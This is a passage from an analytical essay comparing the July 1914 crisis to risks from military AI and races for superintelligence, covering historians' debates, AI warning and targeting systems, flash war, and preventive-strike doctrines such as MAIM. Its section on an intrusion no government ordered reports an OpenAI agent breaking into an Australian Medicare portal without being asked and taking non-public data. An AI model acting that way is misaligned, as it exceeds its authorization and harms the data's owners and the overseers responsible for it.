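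Trachtenberg accepts that the Russian order cut short a political process that might have produced a settlement, but adds that the danger of war had started that process. For most of July hardly anyone discussed what terms might satisfy Austria-Hungary and still leave Serbia independent. Bethmann Hollweg turned to the question only when Russian preparations convinced him that Russia might really fight. The same preparations could also persuade Berlin that Russia was so hostile that it would be better to fight now than later. Trachtenberg calls the preparations a "two-edged sword", and thinks the crisis could easily have ended differently. Russia mobilized its army too quickly, Britain was too slow to use diplomacy, and Germany showed interest in a settlement only at the end.

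His argument refutes the idea that leaders stumbled into war because they had not read their own plans. It is less effective against a milder version of Taylor's thesis, that the plans could leave leaders with two bad choices even if they understood them. Sazonov knew what general mobilization would probably lead to, but he ordered it partly because the army had no reliable smaller step to offer him. Bethmann Hollweg knew that the German plan ruled out waiting, and by 31 July he had no other plan.

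### Preferences and constraints

In *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914* (1990–91), Jack Levy examined how much of the outcome was due to constraints and how much to what the leaders wanted, and whether these factors explained the war better than bad crisis management did. In a later summary, he wrote that alliances, the balance of power, the leaders' interests and domestic problems had already made war probable by the time of the assassination. He thought leaders had only a little room to maneuver, and that it shrank as the crisis went on. If he is right, mobilization plans tightened the constraints in the last few days, after the best chances to avoid war had passed.

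Copeland builds on Levy's approach by asking how each government ranked the possible outcomes. He thinks Trachtenberg treats Germany as willing to risk a general war for a local victory, but as preferring peace to a general war. Copeland himself believes Germany wanted the general war. The two rankings are listed below from best to worst.

| Germany's choice | If Germany was gambling | If Germany wanted a general war |
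|---|---|---|
| First | A local war against Serbia | A continental war with Austria-Hungary's support |
| Second | A negotiated peace | A local war against Serbia |
| Third | Things as they were | A negotiated peace |
| Fourth | A continental war with Austria-Hungary's support | Things as they were |
| Last | A continental war alone | A continental war alone |

Bethmann Hollweg's telegram of 30 July looks like an attempt to back down, as we would expect if Germany had gambled that the other side was bluffing and then discovered it was not. In Copeland's ranking, Germany had no reason to back down, and its late diplomacy was mostly for show, to put the blame on Russia. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch 2012) calls the chancellor's policy a "calculated risk", which fits the gambling interpretation better.

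Copeland's main evidence is the contrast with 1912–13, when Germany held Austria-Hungary back. In February 1913 Bethmann Hollweg told the Austrian foreign minister that Russia could hardly stand by if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. In July 1914 he encouraged such an attack, and on 6 July he told his secretary, Kurt Riezler, that it could lead to a world war. But a diary entry from 5 July records a general view among German leaders that Russia would stay out if Austria-Hungary acted quickly. That Bethmann Hollweg knowingly accepted the risk of a world war does not show that he wanted one.

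Copeland also asks why Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, weeks before it expected to fight there. He thinks Berlin wanted to stop Russia and Austria-Hungary from making peace. A less sinister explanation is that the German army was about to invade Belgium and France, and the government would have struggled to justify this without a war against Russia. If so, the declaration followed from the Schlieffen plan and is better evidence for Taylor than for Copeland.

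### Better now than later

Copeland's view is a more extreme form of the one that made the historian Fritz Fischer famous in the 1960s. Fischer argued that Germany's rulers, worried about their position at home and their isolation abroad, had planned an aggressive war and used the assassination to start it. He put great weight on a meeting of 8 December 1912, later known as the War Council, at which Moltke told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and the sooner it came, the better. The navy was not ready, and the Kaiser reluctantly agreed to wait. Fischer concluded that the men at the meeting had decided on war and only postponed it.

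Few historians still accept that the War Council of December 1912 decided on war. Bethmann Hollweg heard about the meeting only some days later. When the army and navy then brought him their proposals for strengthening Germany's defenses, he described them on 14 December as seeming "entirely unfeasible". He also forbade any press campaign for them. Germany made few economic preparations for the long war that Moltke feared, and on the eve of the war it was spending only about 3.5 percent of its national income on its armed forces. In 1988 Fischer denied ever having claimed that the War Council planned the war, although he had written in his own book that it took "the decision in favour of a war".

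Trachtenberg also found that Fischer had misread important documents. Fischer quoted Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg as admitting on 30 July that Russia's mobilization was not like that of a western power and that Russia did not want war. If Bethmann Hollweg believed this, Germany could have gone on negotiating after the Russian general mobilization, and its claim that the timetable forced its decision was a pretext. But Bethmann Hollweg was summarizing Sazonov's defense of the partial mobilization, and he did not yet know about the general one.

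The more modest claim that fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders readier to risk war has survived better. Russia's armaments program was due for completion by 1917. In 1914 Moltke told the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, but that in two or three years he would not know how to cope with them. Bethmann Hollweg later recalled the soldiers' advice that war was still possible without defeat, "but not in two years". Niall Ferguson makes this fear central to his explanation. In a passage from *The Pity of War* reposted by The Concord Review, he argues that Germany gambled because it believed it was losing the arms race, and that the margin of disadvantage had to be "exceedingly small" for it to take the risk. This is compatible with the theory that large shifts in power cause preventive wars. A state may have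 to expect a steep decline before it starts such a war, but it must also still have a fair chance of winning.

Other historians doubt even the modest claim. Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte deny that Bethmann Hollweg was thinking of a preventive war in July. Stephen Schuker, another contributor to the debate that Robert Jervis and colleagues published, objects that Germany had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Jervis does not think Germany's fear of this was unreasonable, although he allows that it might have found better ways to deal with it.

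Snyder raised a puzzle about 1914 that he sees as exposing the limits of bargaining theory. Suppose Germany's chance of winning was going to fall from 0.6 to 0.4. Its enemies' chance would then rise from 0.4 to 0.6, so they would gain by putting the war off. Yet some of them also thought that 1914 was a good time to fight. On 30 July General Édouard de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, wrote that he had told his government that France would never have a better strategic opportunity. A Russian attaché saw "unconcealed joy" in the French general staff that day. On 31 July a Bavarian general noted "beaming faces everywhere" in the War Ministry in Berlin.

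Both sides could be eager because they had different worries. The Germans worried about Russia's troop numbers and railways, while the French worried about whether Russia would fight beside them. Russia would certainly do so in a war that began over Serbia, but the French could not be as sure of its help if Germany quarreled with France over something else. This fits the emphasis that Snyder places on worries about allies, according to the SIWPS summary.

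Russia is harder to fit into the pattern. Its military program would take another three years to complete, and its war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, took a hard line in official meetings in July 1914 while quietly making sure that Sazonov knew how weak the army was. Russian leaders seem to have accepted war because they would not abandon Serbia, whatever the military balance. In *Correspondence* (Snyder and Levy 2015), Levy replied to Snyder on whether 1914 was everyone's favorite year for war. Even Castelnau privately thought the French army would be better prepared a year later. Copeland adds that France and Russia preferred peace, and wanted to fight in 1914 only because they believed Germany was about to force a war on them anyway.

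### Spreading the responsibility

By the war's centenary, many historians had moved away from Fischer's view. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) emphasizes Serbian nationalism and the Russian measures of 24 and 25 July, which Clark thinks made a general war much more likely. Sean McMeekin's *The Russian Origins of the First World War* (2011) stresses Russia's designs on the Turkish Straits and Austria-Hungary. Otte's *July Crisis* (2014) treats the war more as a tragedy than a crime. He describes Austria-Hungary as acting with the "audacity of despair" and Bethmann Hollweg as trying to keep the Austro-Serbian war local.

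Trachtenberg considers Clark's book by far the most important recent work on the subject, but he finds gaps in it. Clark omits Bethmann Hollweg's telegram of 30 July, and the omission makes Germany look less willing to compromise than it was. Clark also writes that Sazonov never accepted Austria-Hungary's right to act against Serbia, which is hard to reconcile with the talk of a golden bridge. Jervis prefers Otte's book, partly because it is less driven by a storyline. The historian John Röhl, a supporter of Fischer, attributed Clark's success in Germany to a popular longing for a past free of guilt. That may explain why the book sold well, but it does not refute Clark's evidence about Russia.

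1914-1918-online reports heavy criticism of McMeekin's claims about Russian responsibility, notably from Dominic Lieven, a historian of imperial Russia. A St Petersburg newspaper called for the breakup of Austria-Hungary in April 1914, and a month later a leading member of the government told the French ambassador that Russia would have to annex Galicia if Emperor Franz Joseph stepped down. But Copeland argues that most senior Russian officials wanted to avoid a major war until their army was ready. Russia could have had these ambitions and still preferred to pursue them after 1917.

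Schuker has a broader objection to spreading the responsibility evenly. He argues that in France and Russia mainly soldiers thought in terms of preventive war, and they had little power over policy, while soldiers in Germany had a great deal. The best evidence against him is a note by the French president, Raymond Poincaré, who feared on 6 August that Germany might accept an American offer to mediate. A settlement would have left Germany as strong as ever and France facing new threats later. But Germany had already invaded Belgium and declared war on France by then, so the note is better evidence of why Poincaré wanted to go on fighting than of what he wanted in July.

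Each of these readings would direct attention to something different in a later rivalry.

| Reading | Main cause of the war | What it implies for a later comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Plans that turned a precaution into an attack | Look for preparations that nobody can pause, and give leaders smaller steps to take |
| Albertini | Political gambling, made fatal by the German plan | Political misjudgment and rigid plans are most dangerous together |
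| Trachtenberg | Governments knowingly ran risks to win concessions | More time would help only if governments used it to discuss terms |
| Levy | Interests and alliances that left little room for choice, and less as the crisis went on | Act before a crisis, while leaders still have alternatives |
| Fischer and Copeland | German leaders wanted a war while they could still win it | Ask whether a country that expects to fall behind thinks it could win today |
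| Snyder | Each power's worries about its allies and its politics at home | Two rivals can both believe that time is against them, so measuring the gap between them is not enough |
| Clark | Decisions in several capitals, including Belgrade and St Petersburg, that made one another worse | Study smaller states and allies as well as the two main rivals |
| McMeekin | Russian ambitions at the Straits and in Austria-Hungary | Look for gains that a government hopes to make under cover of a crisis |
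| Otte | Desperation in Vienna and failed attempts to keep the war local | Ask what a weakening ally might do, and who could restrain it |

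## Military AI and the time leaders have to decide

Russia's mobilization put pressure on Germany in July 1914 because each day took away time that the German war plan needed. Military AI would create similar pressure if one government's precautions left its rival too little time to negotiate before responding. A crisis could involve a false alarm from a warning system, a government handing over control of its weapons in advance, autonomous forces starting to fight each other, or a state fearing the loss of its secret access to an enemy's computers. No crisis has yet followed any of these sequences to the end. The evidence comes from the Cold War, the 2026 war with Iran and an intrusion into Australian government computers.

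### Warnings that come from machines

In September 1983 the Soviet Union's Oko satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Michael Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. But Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would still have had to decide whether to believe the alarm. They would have had very little time, because a missile takes about half an hour to fly from the United States to Russia.

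Oko did not use machine learning. A government could now train a model to recognize missile launches, hoping for earlier warning. But as Horowitz points out, nobody has a large set of recorded nuclear attacks to train it on, so it would have to learn from simulations. An enemy might also feed it false signals. Officers who had seen it work well for years might stop questioning it, a habit known as automation bias, and their commanders might put fewer of them on watch.

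Even a very accurate warning system becomes dangerous when leaders already expect an attack. Suppose one never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000.

| Chance of an attack that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% |

In calm times, an officer who dismisses an alarm will almost always be right. In a crisis, a leader who already puts the chance of an attack that day at one in a hundred will be 99 percent sure that an alarm is real. If that fear is exaggerated and the true chance is one in a million, the alarm is almost certainly false, but the leader cannot know this.

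The watch officer, the high command and the head of government could each stop this sequence by waiting. Waiting did not help Germany in 1914, because the Russian army really was mobilizing. But leaders can recognize a false alarm of a missile attack within the hour, when no missiles arrive. A government with a secure second-strike capability can wait that long and still retaliate, but one that expects to lose its weapons in the attack may not dare to wait.

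### Targeting in the Iran war

AI has already shortened the time that armed forces take to choose targets. The United States used AI on a large scale in the war on Iran that it and Israel began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. An officer can, for example, ask it for a list of missile batteries ranked by importance. The system suggests which unit should attack and with what weapons. After a strike, it uses the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes.

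The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, an average of one every 86 seconds. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days. These figures exaggerate how rushed each decision was, because many officers worked in parallel and could have prepared some targets before the war. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, as saying that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review each target.

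One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, has identified by name at least 157 people who died there, 123 of them children. An unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault. By late November the Pentagon had not published the results of its full investigation. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school.

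AI's role in the Minab school strike is still disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and blamed human error. Klare writes that the military's preliminary assessment described a site added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored the targeting software's repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg reported in September that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven, according to the French site Developpez in *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid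 Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) points instead to the Pentagon's decision in 2025 to end a program that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack.

These accounts are mostly consistent. The data were old, the software passed them on, and people in a hurry skipped the check that could have caught the error. Nobody has shown that a slower campaign without AI would have spared the school. In 1988, with no AI involved, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

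Maven sped up a war that President Trump had already ordered. It shortened the time between finding a target and attacking it, which is different from shortening the time a president has to choose between war and peace. The time for that choice would shrink only if an opponent feared becoming the target of such a campaign and acted first.

### Orders given in advance

The strikes on the first day also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, kept fighting under his son. A nuclear power that feared losing its leaders this way might let local commanders use nuclear weapons without a further order, which strategists call pre-delegation. It might also plan to launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles landed. Horowitz explains that AI could encourage both because, if it makes conventional war much faster, leaders may fear losing before they have time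 to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons.

During the Cold War the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter in case its leaders could no longer give orders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most of the accounts Horowitz draws on, Perimeter would detect a nuclear attack and try to reach the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the launch order. The United States also automated the delivery of launch orders, but a person had to start the process.

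Perimeter may have made the Soviet Union less likely to launch on a false alarm. Leaders who trust their forces to retaliate after their deaths have less reason to act on a doubtful warning. But such a system could misclassify an accident as an attack if communications happened to be down.

A government can withdraw delegated authority only while it can still reach the people or machines that hold it. In 1914 leaders could take orders back, as the tsar and the Kaiser both briefly did. Delegation is also easier to hide than mobilization. A rival that did not know an enemy had delegated launch authority might cause a nuclear launch by cutting the enemy's communications to prevent one.

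Governments have been wary of removing human operators from the weapons themselves. Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers, but the United States rejected the idea for its B-21 bomber. General Robin Rand, who then led the Air Force's nuclear command, said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop".

### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on American policy on autonomous weapons, uses the term "flash war" for fighting that machines start or escalate before people can intervene. The name comes from "flash crashes" in financial markets, in which prices suddenly collapse as trading programs react to one another within milliseconds.

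In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre explains why armed forces might accept this danger. He quotes Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". A force that waits for human approval could lose to one that does not. Each side therefore automates more to keep up, and both end up with less control. So far, armed forces have let machines fire this quickly mainly to protect ships, bases and vehicles from incoming rockets and missiles.

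In one hypothetical case, American and Chinese robot boats are shadowing each other near Taiwan. One boat mistakes a sharp turn for an attack and fires. The other side's boats fire back, and nearby drones that share their data join in. The exchange is over before the commanders receive their first report.

Whether such a clash grows depends on how strongly each side's machines reply. If every reply is 20 percent stronger than the attack it answers, the tenth reply will be about six times as strong as the first attack. If every reply is 10 percent weaker, the tenth will be about a third as strong. These figures are the same whether each reply takes a second or a day, but a day gives people time to change the rules the machines follow. When replies take only a second, the outcome depends on limits that officers and engineers set months earlier.

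Stock exchanges deal with flash crashes using "circuit breakers", which automatically stop trading when prices move too fast. A regulator can impose them on every trader at once. Scharre notes that states have no such regulator and would have to agree on limits themselves. A navy could program its boats to stop after one exchange of fire and wait for orders, but it might not want to if it expected the other side's boats to keep firing.

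The comparison with markets is also limited because autonomous weapons run out of ammunition and have limited range. To turn a skirmish into a general war, a government has to send more forces, which usually takes hours or days and involves its leaders. Ministers in 1914 had to sign orders before the armies fought, whereas leaders in a flash war would have to decide how to respond after fighting had already caused losses. They would have more freedom than the term "flash war" implies, unless they had already delegated authority over larger weapons too.

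### Secret access that may not last

Cyber operations are the closest match to the German problem in 1914. Suppose a state has secretly entered the network that runs its rival's air defenses. In peacetime it can wait there. When a crisis begins, the rival changes passwords, installs updates and disconnects machines. If these measures have a 30 percent chance each day of shutting the intruder out, the intruder has about a one-in-three chance of still being inside after three days. The intruding state's commanders will therefore want to use the access before they lose it.

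The rival's precautions put the intruder under time pressure, much as Russia's mobilization put pressure on Germany, even though the rival has done nothing aggressive and may not know that anyone is in its network. But the German staff thought that delay could lose the war, whereas an intruder usually stands to lose only one advantage among several. The intruder's political leaders can accept that loss and refuse permission to attack.

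AI could make this pressure stronger or weaker. Faster repairs, like the thousand fixes Linux developers made in a month, could strengthen it by shortening the time an intruder can count on having access. But an attacker whose own AI can quickly find another way in has less to fear from losing the first. The pressure would be greatest where access is hard to replace, as it probably would be in a well-guarded military network.

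### An intrusion that no government ordered

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the episode from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. It hacked into the portal after failing to get non-public data from another agency, and took both public and non-public data.

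OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed government websites without authorization during internal training and evaluation. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that the company named four agencies. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent in the Medicare portal had reached patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the data as "not particularly sensitive" in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), but he was concerned that the agent had broken in although "it wasn't asked to".

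The breach led to a diplomatic complaint but not a crisis, partly because Australia did not notice it. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the event. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

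A similar intrusion into a Chinese military network during a confrontation over Taiwan could be far more dangerous if China detected it within the hour. Chinese leaders would find an American company's software in their systems and have to guess whether the US government had sent it. US leaders might not know either, and even if they could truthfully deny ordering the intrusion, they might be unable to explain it for weeks.

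Cory Alpert writes in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the Australian breach raised, for the first time, the prospect of hostile actions by AI "without a political decision behind them". In this respect the breach resembles the assassination at Sarajevo more than it resembles mobilization. Some Serbian officers had helped the assassins, but historians have found no order from Serbia's government. Austria-Hungary held Serbia responsible anyway and used the murder as grounds for war. A hostile action by AI would likewise be much more dangerous if the victim were looking for a reason to fight.

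### How AI could give leaders more time

AI might also slow a crisis down. If two independent warning systems each raise a false alarm on one day in 10,000, both will do so on the same day only once in 100 million days. A government that waits for both alarms before acting will avoid responding to most false ones. The benefit shrinks if the systems are not independent, for instance because engineers trained both on the same simulated attacks.

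AI can also check old information. After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). But if the reports of ignored warnings are correct, better checks will help only when commanders allow time for them.

Uncrewed forces may make losses easier to tolerate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump planned to retaliate but called off the strikes, and wrote on Twitter that the expected deaths were "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He might have found it harder to hold back if a pilot had died. But governments may also send drones into places where they would not risk a crew, and their opponents may be more willing to shoot at them. Uncrewed forces could therefore cause more incidents while making each one less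 likely to lead to war.

Horowitz thinks many of the more alarming scenarios require governments to act against their own interests. Leaders want to keep their options open and generally dislike giving up control over nuclear weapons. Armed forces want equipment that works and are slow to adopt systems they cannot test properly. He expects the risk to change over time, because users tend to trust a new technology too much at first and may later trust it too little.

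In his view, the choice to automate depends mainly on a government's confidence in its second-strike capability. A state that is sure its weapons would survive an attack gains little from an automatic response, but one that doubts this may accept much greater risks. AI that made a country's submarines or missile launchers easier to find would therefore give that country a reason to automate its response.

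### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons or stop using them. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The American promise is broader, because the word "informing" also covers the warnings and assessments a president receives before deciding. A leader could act on a false alarm from an AI system without breaking the promise Biden and Xi made. Neither promise covers conventional forces or cyber operations, where flash wars and the fear of losing access would begin.

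The statement by Biden and Xi is not a treaty and has no means of verification. Biden left office two months later, so in 2026 the statement's force depends on whether Xi and Trump choose to respect it. When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, Alpert called the visit an opportunity to put "meaningful guard rails in place", which suggests he did not think the existing ones were enough.

Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which aims to establish shared norms. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The new agreement would give governments a forum for sharing information about the autonomous systems they deploy. If two countries' autonomous boats fired on each other, officials on both sides would then be more likely to recognize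 a malfunction.

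## Whether a state would attack to stop a rival's AI breakthrough

False alarms and clashes between machines could start a war that no government had chosen. A government might also start one deliberately because it expected a rival's AI project to succeed. That would be a preventive war, like the one German generals urged before 1914 because they feared Russia's growth. No government is known to have attacked an AI project for this reason, so the evidence consists of arguments about what a rational government would do and of past attempts to stop rivals from getting nuclear weapons.

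### The case for striking early

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race for superintelligence could cause a war between great powers if two assumptions are true. One is that the first country to have superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman take both assumptions from Americans who want to race, and do not defend either.

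Suppose the United States is ahead. China would expect American superintelligence to make its nuclear deterrent useless. The United States could promise not to exploit this advantage, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once China could no longer deter it. This is an extreme case of the large, sudden shift in power that meets Powell's condition for preventive war. China would have to act before the project was finished, because afterwards it could no longer threaten anyone.

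An all-out attack on the United States would cause the disaster China wanted to avoid. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect a limited one, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or possibly tactical nuclear weapons against data centers and chip factories. China would be betting that the United States was also too afraid of nuclear war to escalate. They think the option of a non-nuclear strike might make an attack more likely, because such a strike would seem less provocative. They call such an attack preemptive, although it would be preventive in the usual sense.

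A rough calculation shows how the decision to strike depends on three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the rival, if left alone, gains a decisive advantage and uses it to subjugate the state that is behind. Let s be the chance that a strike prevents this, and w the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war. If nuclear war would be twice as bad as subjugation, and other harms are ignored, striking makes sense only if q × s is greater than 2w.

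| Chance that the strike works (s) | Chance that it leads to nuclear war (w) | How likely subjugation must be to justify a strike (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | More than about 13% |
| 50% | 5% | More than 20% |
| 50% | 20% | More than 80% |
| 20% | 20% | No probability is high enough |

A leader who accepts Fearon's view that superintelligence could not disarm a nuclear power would put q close to zero and leave the rival alone. A leader who accepts Aschenbrenner's view might put q above one half. The two could reach opposite decisions even if they agreed about everything else, including the danger of nuclear war.

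Katzke and Futerman see three ways a country could race without a serious risk of attack. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. It might hide the project, but a project this size needs so much power, equipment and staff that rivals would probably notice. Or its rivals might think they had a good enough chance of winning to make an attack unnecessary. This requires a close race, which leaves no time to spare for safety. A gap of three months between the best public American and Chinese models looks more like a close race than a large lead.

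China could also keep up without attacking if it can steal American models, although the United States would then gain little by racing. Making American laboratories too secure to steal from is sensible for other reasons, but it would remove that option and could therefore make an attack more likely. It might also make an attack easier, because Katzke and Futerman expect the strictest security to require concentrating the project in fewer places.

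Their argument is weakest on timing. They acknowledge that a country could gain a decisive advantage gradually, but think this less likely, partly because its rivals would see it coming and interfere. A sudden leap would give rivals the strongest reason to attack, but might give them no clear warning. A preventive attack therefore requires a leap large enough to frighten a rival that also detects it early enough to stop it.

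### How much trust would restraint take?

Katzke and Futerman argue that neither side has to accept this danger, because both would be better off if neither built superintelligence. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does but wants to race if the other races. The payoffs below follow that description. In their paper's table, the 2 and the 0 are swapped, which would make holding back the better choice even against a rival that races.

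| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it is at least 89 percent sure that its rival will race. Racing alone is worth only 2 because the winner might lose control of its superintelligence, provoke a war, or see a small group use the technology to seize power at home.

Another example in the same paper leads to the opposite conclusion. In it, the US government believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States does not. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China going ahead was below 10 percent. The difference between the examples comes from how good it would be to win safely. If that were better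 than mutual restraint, as some advocates of racing believe, even complete trust that China would hold back would not be enough to stop the United States from building.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They propose mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a counterpart to the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each country would expect its rivals to sabotage any bid it made for AI dominance, so none would try. They believe the great powers are already close to this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and every country has reason to fear both a rival that controls superintelligence and one that loses control of it.

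Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the forecast by Hendrycks and his co-authors as one about survival. In this version, great powers will fear for their security if a rival alone builds superintelligence, so they will use force to stop it. They will start with cyberattacks on data centers and go as far as strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that training requires. Hendrycks et al. describe a series of increasingly severe steps, each with its own difficulty.

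| Step | What the rival does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out how far the project has got | It may miss a project kept away from ordinary networks |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or malware to spoil training runs | The victim may take the damage for an ordinary fault and carry on |
| Open cyberattack | Shuts down cooling systems or nearby power plants | Engineers may soon restore service |
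| Physical attack | Destroys data centers | It means attacking the territory of a nuclear power |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | The conflict may become a general war |

The authors expect the early steps to be enough and think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. But covert sabotage can deter only if the victim eventually learns that it was sabotage. A state that wants its warning understood has to act more openly, which puts pressure on the other government to respond.

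For MAIM to work, each side must be able to detect a dangerous project in time and disable it. The side under attack must also understand that the attacker wants only to stop the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, build large data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allow inspections, using AI to help protect commercial secrets.

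Both sides must also stay vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defenses so that each could still retaliate. A country that buried its data centers or built them to survive attack might only want to protect its economy, but its rivals could suspect it of preparing a bid for dominance, which would give them a reason to attack before it finished building.

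MAIM requires a government to attack a rival that has not attacked it, based on a judgment about software, whereas under the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction a country retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. The MAIM threat is also harder to keep ready, because it may depend on secret access to the rival's networks that a routine repair could end.

### The objections from RAND

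In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that these conditions can be met. An attacker would have too many targets to disable and would struggle to observe its rival's progress. Neither side would have a clear threshold for when a project had become intolerable.

The number of targets matters less than it would in a nuclear first strike, because a surviving data center can only continue the work slowly, while a surviving missile can destroy a city. Suppose a country trains its best model at twenty sites and an attacker disables eighteen of them. A training run that needed all twenty sites for six months would take five years at the remaining two, if it could run there at all.

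Sabotaging a rival's computers would cause a shorter delay if the rival could rent or seize others. It might also come too late if the dangerous model already existed, because engineers can copy a finished model's files and store them elsewhere, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Sabotage would therefore work best before the breakthrough, when the attacker would have the least evidence to justify it.

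Future data centers may be easier to target. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* considers what would happen if much of a country's economic activity came to depend on a few dozen huge computing sites, and urges planners to think about protecting them from sabotage, cyberattacks and military strikes. Such concentration would weaken the first RAND objection, but each strike would also do more harm to the victim and so be more likely to provoke retaliation.

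The objection that a state can't reliably observe a rival's progress is harder to answer. Satellites can photograph a data center but can't show whether its computers are serving customers or training a superintelligence. The important advance might be a new training method that changes nothing visible from outside the building. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot be counted the way aircraft and missiles can, and that experts' assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. A government could therefore attack a project years from success, or wait too long.

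The main candidate for the threshold that could trigger an attack is the point at which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds the next. AI already speeds up research somewhat, and no single event marks the change from a useful assistant to an automated laboratory. If China would tolerate 70 percent automation of research but not 90 percent, American officials might not know that, and Chinese intelligence might be unable to measure the difference.

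Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that rivals can learn a lot by spying on AI companies, whose security is poor, so they don't have to judge progress from satellite photographs. They regard largely autonomous AI research as a workable red line even if its exact position is uncertain, because a government that doesn't know where the line is may stay well away from it. They also argue that an attack would not have to disable every computer, as long as the threat makes a bid for dominance seem not worth attempting.

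The reply about spying is persuasive today, but it depends on security staying poor, and the governments most worried about sabotage would be the first to improve it. The reply about vague thresholds works only when a developer loses little by stopping. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, with its government behind it, is more likely to advance in small steps, treating each unpunished step as permission for the next, than to stay well away from a line that may not exist.

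Even if the critics are right that MAIM would be a poor deterrent, a government might still attack, because a leader who doubts that sabotage will work may try it if doing nothing seems worse. Some writers would drop the threat of attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* relies instead on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on withstanding whatever advanced AI brings.

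### When preventive attacks become likely

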